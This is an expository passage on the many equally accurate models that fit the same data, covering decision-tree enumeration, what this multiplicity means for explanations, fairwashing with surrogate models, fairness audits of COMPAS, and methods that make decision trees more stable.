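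These methods all need yes-or-no features, so an analyst must first turn a number such as age into questions such as "is this person 24 or younger?" Using only a few fixed cut-offs can miss many good trees, and even important features. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) considers every cut-off but skips those that cannot give a tree within the error limit. Suppose every tree that starts with a cut-off of 24 is at least 20 errors over the limit. If only eight people are aged 25, moving the cut-off to 25 can remove at most eight errors, so the algorithm can skip 25.

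On a bike-sharing dataset, ArborEnum found the full set in 23 minutes, compared with 24 hours for SORTD. Its fastest approximate versions took eight seconds. Neither the PRAXIS paper nor the ArborEnum paper cites Hara's work.

### Choosing from the list

Hara and Ishihata ended their paper with the open problem of how a user can find a good model on the list without checking every one. Faster algorithms make this problem worse by producing longer lists. If the user has a second goal that a computer can measure, a program can search the list for the model that best meets it. This does not help a doctor who can recognise a good model only by looking at it.

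Users who want to know which features matter may not need the whole list of trees. Arslan and colleagues measured feature importance from the best 10,000 trees for each of 29 datasets, then repeated the analysis with fewer trees. The best 100 trees gave nearly the same five most important features for 26 datasets, and the single best tree did the same for 19. The full ranking of features was less stable, remaining similar for 17 datasets with 100 trees and for only five with a single tree.

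## What many good models imply for explanations and fairness

The long lists of good models support a general argument about explanation:

1. People read the single model that a learning method returns as the explanation of the data.
2. For many datasets, other models predict about equally well.
3. Some of those models rely on different features, so they would give a different explanation.
4. The data give no good reason to prefer one of these explanations to the others.
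5. Therefore, a single model shown alone hides explanations that the data support about equally well.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise comes from Hara and Maehara and from Hara and Ishihata, who assert it without measuring it. It is plausible wherever someone publishes a list of selected genes or risk factors, but irrelevant to a spam filter that nobody inspects. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, note that in standard learning theory the choice among equally complex good models should not matter as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but that theory is about average performance. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, point out that models with similar overall performance can differ markedly in their predictions for individuals.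 The choice can therefore matter to someone refused a loan even if nobody treats the model as an explanation.

Strong evidence supports the second premise for tables of noisy records. Rudin and colleagues trained seven kinds of model to predict loan defaults from the records of FICO, a US credit-scoring company. Six had average test accuracies between 72.0% and 73.8%, and the seventh reached 69.7%. There may be fewer good models when the data contain little noise, but not always. For example, almost any method can read the handwritten digits in the MNIST image collection, because the digits are easy to tell apart.

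Whether models perform "about equally well" also depends on the tolerance and on the cases used to compare them. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that some researchers require a good fit to the training data and others require good performance on unseen data. Even a test on unseen data may be too small to show whether two models are equally accurate. Hara and Ishihata tested their COMPAS models on 721 people. If two models disagree about 72 of them, chance alone typically produces an accuracy gap of about 1.2 percentage points (√72 ÷ 721), even when the models are equally accurate in the wider population. A smaller gap shows neither which model is better nor that they are equal.

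More test cases do not help if they don't represent the people a model will be used on. A bank learns whether an applicant would default only if it makes the loan. Coston and colleagues built a simulation from 7,414 applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, of which 44.9% had led to a loan. In the simulation, testing only on funded applicants made some models look more accurate than they were and understated the gap in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged areas and everyone else. Anyone who calls two models equally good should therefore test them on the population they will be used on and check whether the result holds under a stricter tolerance.

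For the third premise, Rudin and colleagues measured how much several of the FICO models relied on each feature. They shuffled one feature's values among the applicants and recorded how much the model's loss rose:

| Model | Outside risk estimate | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (many small trees combined) | 18% | 1% | 3% |
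| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The two-layer model was slightly more accurate than the logistic regression and did not depend on the use of revolving credit at all. Someone who saw only the logistic regression would conclude that this feature matters most.

Models that use different features do not always give different explanations, though. In the newsgroup data, "610" and "centris" both refer to a Mac, so a reader learns much the same from either word. With two correlated genes, the difference matters because a biologist has to decide which one to study. A single model can also identify the main features fairly well, as the best tree did for most of the datasets that Arslan and colleagues analysed.

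The fourth premise holds only for the data at hand. A new experiment can count against a model that fits well, and so can other knowledge, as when the word "gordon" turned out to come from one person's email signature. Merging the models does not remove the need to choose. Breiman suggested combining many good models into one, but Fisher and colleagues reply that there may be many good combinations too.

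If a model leaves out a feature, that is only weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant. This does not mean that every explanation on the list is true, or that none of them is.

### Explaining the data and explaining a model

So far, the models have all been explanations of the data, and accuracy measures how often their predictions match real outcomes. A surrogate explanation has a different target. It is a simple model that imitates a complex one, and its quality measure is fidelity, the share of cases on which the two give the same output:

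fidelity(e) = (number of cases where e(x) = b(x)) / (number of cases)

Here b is the complex model and e is the surrogate. Suppose b is right about seven of ten loan applicants, and e agrees with b on nine of the ten. The fidelity of e is 90%, but e is right about only six applicants if b was right about the one on whom they differ, and eight if b was wrong. A surrogate can therefore have high fidelity but poor accuracy if the model it imitates is inaccurate.

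Evidence that many models fit the same data is not evidence that many surrogates fit the same model. Noise in real outcomes is a major reason why many models fit the same data. A fixed model's outputs contain no such noise, since the same input always gives the same output. Rudin and colleagues say that simple models will therefore generally fit a complex model's outputs less well than more elaborate models do, even where the simple models predict the real outcomes just as well.

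Several surrogates can still exist because users accept imperfect fidelity. Two surrogates that each have 90% fidelity may disagree on up to 20% of cases. Experiments are needed to find out whether they also disagree about something important, such as how the model treats men and women.

### What an auditor can learn from a surrogate

Hara helped run such experiments on fairwashing, which means giving a false impression of fairness. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) drew on his earlier work on model enumeration. One experiment used the Adult Income data, US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The shares of men and women predicted to earn that much differed by 0.13 in the original model, but by 0.058 in a surrogate that matched 90.8% of the model's predictions.

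High fidelity does not rule out a misleading explanation, because fidelity depends on how many people get a different output from the surrogate than from the model, regardless of which group they belong to. An auditor who has the model's outputs and knows each person's group can calculate the gap between groups without a surrogate.

In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues proposed a more informative measure: the range of unfairness among all surrogates of a given type that reach a chosen level of fidelity. Suppose a model has a gap of 0.20. If every surrogate with at least 95% fidelity has a gap between 0.17 and 0.23, any of them gives the auditor roughly the right answer. If the gaps run from 0.02 to 0.25, a surrogate with a small gap is almost no evidence that the model is fair.

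They find the lower end of the range with a method from Coston and colleagues, which solves this problem:

minimise disparity(f), subject to loss(f) ≤ ε

The disparity is the difference between two groups in the model's average prediction, or a similar measure. The largest acceptable loss is ε. Maximising the disparity under the same limit gives the upper end of its range. For surrogates, the loss measures disagreement with the complex model.

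Aïvodji and colleagues applied this to neural networks, using logistic regression models as surrogates at fidelity levels from 70% to 98%. The range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, so a surrogate is a less reliable guide to fairness there. The networks themselves had gaps of 0.16 between men and women on Adult Income and 0.28 between African-American and Caucasian defendants on COMPAS.

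The measure requires the complex model's outputs, so an auditor who has only a surrogate and a fidelity figure can't use it. A regulator with access to those outputs could use it to decide what fidelity to require for a given kind of data, or whether to accept surrogates as evidence of fairness at all. The range covers only the type of surrogate searched, and another type might have a wider range.

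In *Explainable AI and Its Reliability*, Hara (2025) reviews the main ways of explaining models, along with research showing that these explanations may not always be reliable.

### Looking for a fairer model

Coston and colleagues designed their method for models that predict real outcomes. When many such models perform about equally well, a developer can look for a fairer one among them. Switching to that model changes the decisions people receive, whereas a fairer-looking surrogate only describes the same decisions differently.

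They used the method to audit COMPAS, the commercial risk score whose public data appear throughout this research. They set ε at 1% above the loss of COMPAS itself and searched logistic regression models that used only a defendant's age and number of prior offences. The table gives the difference in average predicted risk between black and white defendants, measured on the half of the data not used for training:

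| Defendants compared | Smallest gap among good models | Largest gap among good models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

On all three measures, COMPAS had a larger gap than any model in the set. Among all defendants, the range includes zero, so a good model could give black and white defendants the same average score. But among people who did not reoffend, even the fairest good model gave black defendants a higher average risk than white defendants. Coston and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to remove this gap without harming performance.

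The audit's records exclude defendants who remained in jail. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, also used up to 137 features that are not public, so the search could not consider models built on them, some of which might be fairer than any in the table. The audit still shows that a good alternative to COMPAS exists, because showing this takes only one example.

Such an example can matter in US discrimination law. A lender whose practice disadvantages a protected group may have to justify it by "business necessity". Coston and colleagues argue that this is difficult if another model would perform as well with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. Failing to find one is weaker evidence than finding one, because a fairer model may exist in a family that nobody searched.

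The method's solution can be a random mixture of two models, each used with a certain probability. Two applicants with identical records could then receive different scores, which might trouble a court.

Rudin and colleagues favor finding the whole Rashomon set first, so that a developer can try any fairness measure without a new search. If the set is complete, the developer can also use it to show that no fairer model exists within that family and tolerance. Rudin and colleagues argue that a trade-off between accuracy and fairness may not exist in practice, and cite Coston and colleagues among their evidence. The COMPAS audit supports this only in part, because it found a fairer model with almost no loss in performance but no good model that removed every gap.

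The existence of many good models is also a problem for research that claims to have made models fairer. In a 2024 study, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues averaged models trained on different random samples of standard fairness datasets and found that the averaged models were already fair. Some reported improvements may therefore have come from starting with one model that happened to be unfair. A developer comparing a new model with the old one should check how much the disparity changes when only the training sample changes.

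### Expert intuition and long lists

People may choose a model from a list for reasons other than fairness. Hara and Ishihata also want users to be able to find a model closer to their intuition, but that intuition may be wrong. A loan officer prejudiced against one neighbourhood could use the list to find an accurate model that seems to confirm the prejudice.

Showing only one model does not prevent this, because an analyst can keep changing the settings until the expert is satisfied, and the report may not mention the rejected versions. A published list at least lets others see what the expert turned down. A stronger safeguard is for the expert to state requirements beforehand, such as that predicted risk must never fall as missed payments rise. Rudin and colleagues see it as an advantage that users can apply knowledge they had not specified in advance. This is convenient, but it makes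 it harder to tell knowledge from preference.

A long list may also confuse the people it is meant to help. Hara and Maehara addressed this by showing a few very different solutions. Rudin and colleagues point instead to interactive tools such as TimberTrek, which lets users explore 1,365 good decision trees for the COMPAS data. They write that people can easily explore even hundreds of millions of models if the display organises them well. They show screenshots of two tools but report no test of whether users choose better models or understand the data better. Such a test would need to compare people who see a list with people who see one model, and include cases where the users' first intuition is wrong.

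### Making a single model more stable

Hara has also worked on making a single model more dependable. The University of Electro-Communications' flyer for a 2025 talk by Hara, *Making Machine Learning and AI Easier and More Convenient*, lists both "discovery of diverse knowledge" and "discovery of stable knowledge". Hara's final report on a project that ran from 2020 to 2024, *Communication Between Machine Learning Models and Users*, gives one reason for wanting stability. When an analyst retrains a model to fix something users dislike, the users will not want the rest of the model to change completely.

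Near-ties make such changes likely. *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning* (Hara and Yoshida, 2023) gives an example in which two possible questions for a decision tree score 90 and 89. The usual greedy method picks the first. If removing some data changes the scores to 85 and 86, it picks the second, and everything below that question may change too.

Their method chooses between the questions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score), so a larger λ favors higher scores more strongly. If λ is 0.05, the first question has a 51% chance before the data change and a 49% chance afterwards. The method reuses the same random numbers when it retrains, so a small change in the probabilities rarely changes the choice. With new random numbers, the two runs could still pick different questions.

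Hara and Yoshida measure a decision tree's stability by removing one training case, retraining, and counting how many parts of the tree change. The average of this count over all training cases is the average sensitivity. They prove an upper limit on it that is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training cases. Their accuracy guarantee is weaker, because for the version fast enough to use in practice, it compares the tree only with the best tree that has a single split.

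In one experiment, Hara and Yoshida trained trees on breast cancer data 100 times, each time leaving out a random 10% of the training cases. The most common tree appeared 72 times with their method and 10 times with the greedy method. On most of the larger datasets, more stable trees had lower training accuracy, though the loss in test accuracy was limited. On one genetics dataset, however, the greedy trees tended to be both less stable and less accurate. They suggest that the greedy method had overfitted, because few training cases reached the lower parts of these deep trees.

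Stability makes it less likely that a tree's structure depends on a few particular cases, but it does not show that the tree is the only good explanation. In the example with scores of 90 and 89, a different set of random numbers could have led to the other question, and the method would then have returned that tree just as consistently. A user who sees only the stable tree would not know that the other was almost as good.
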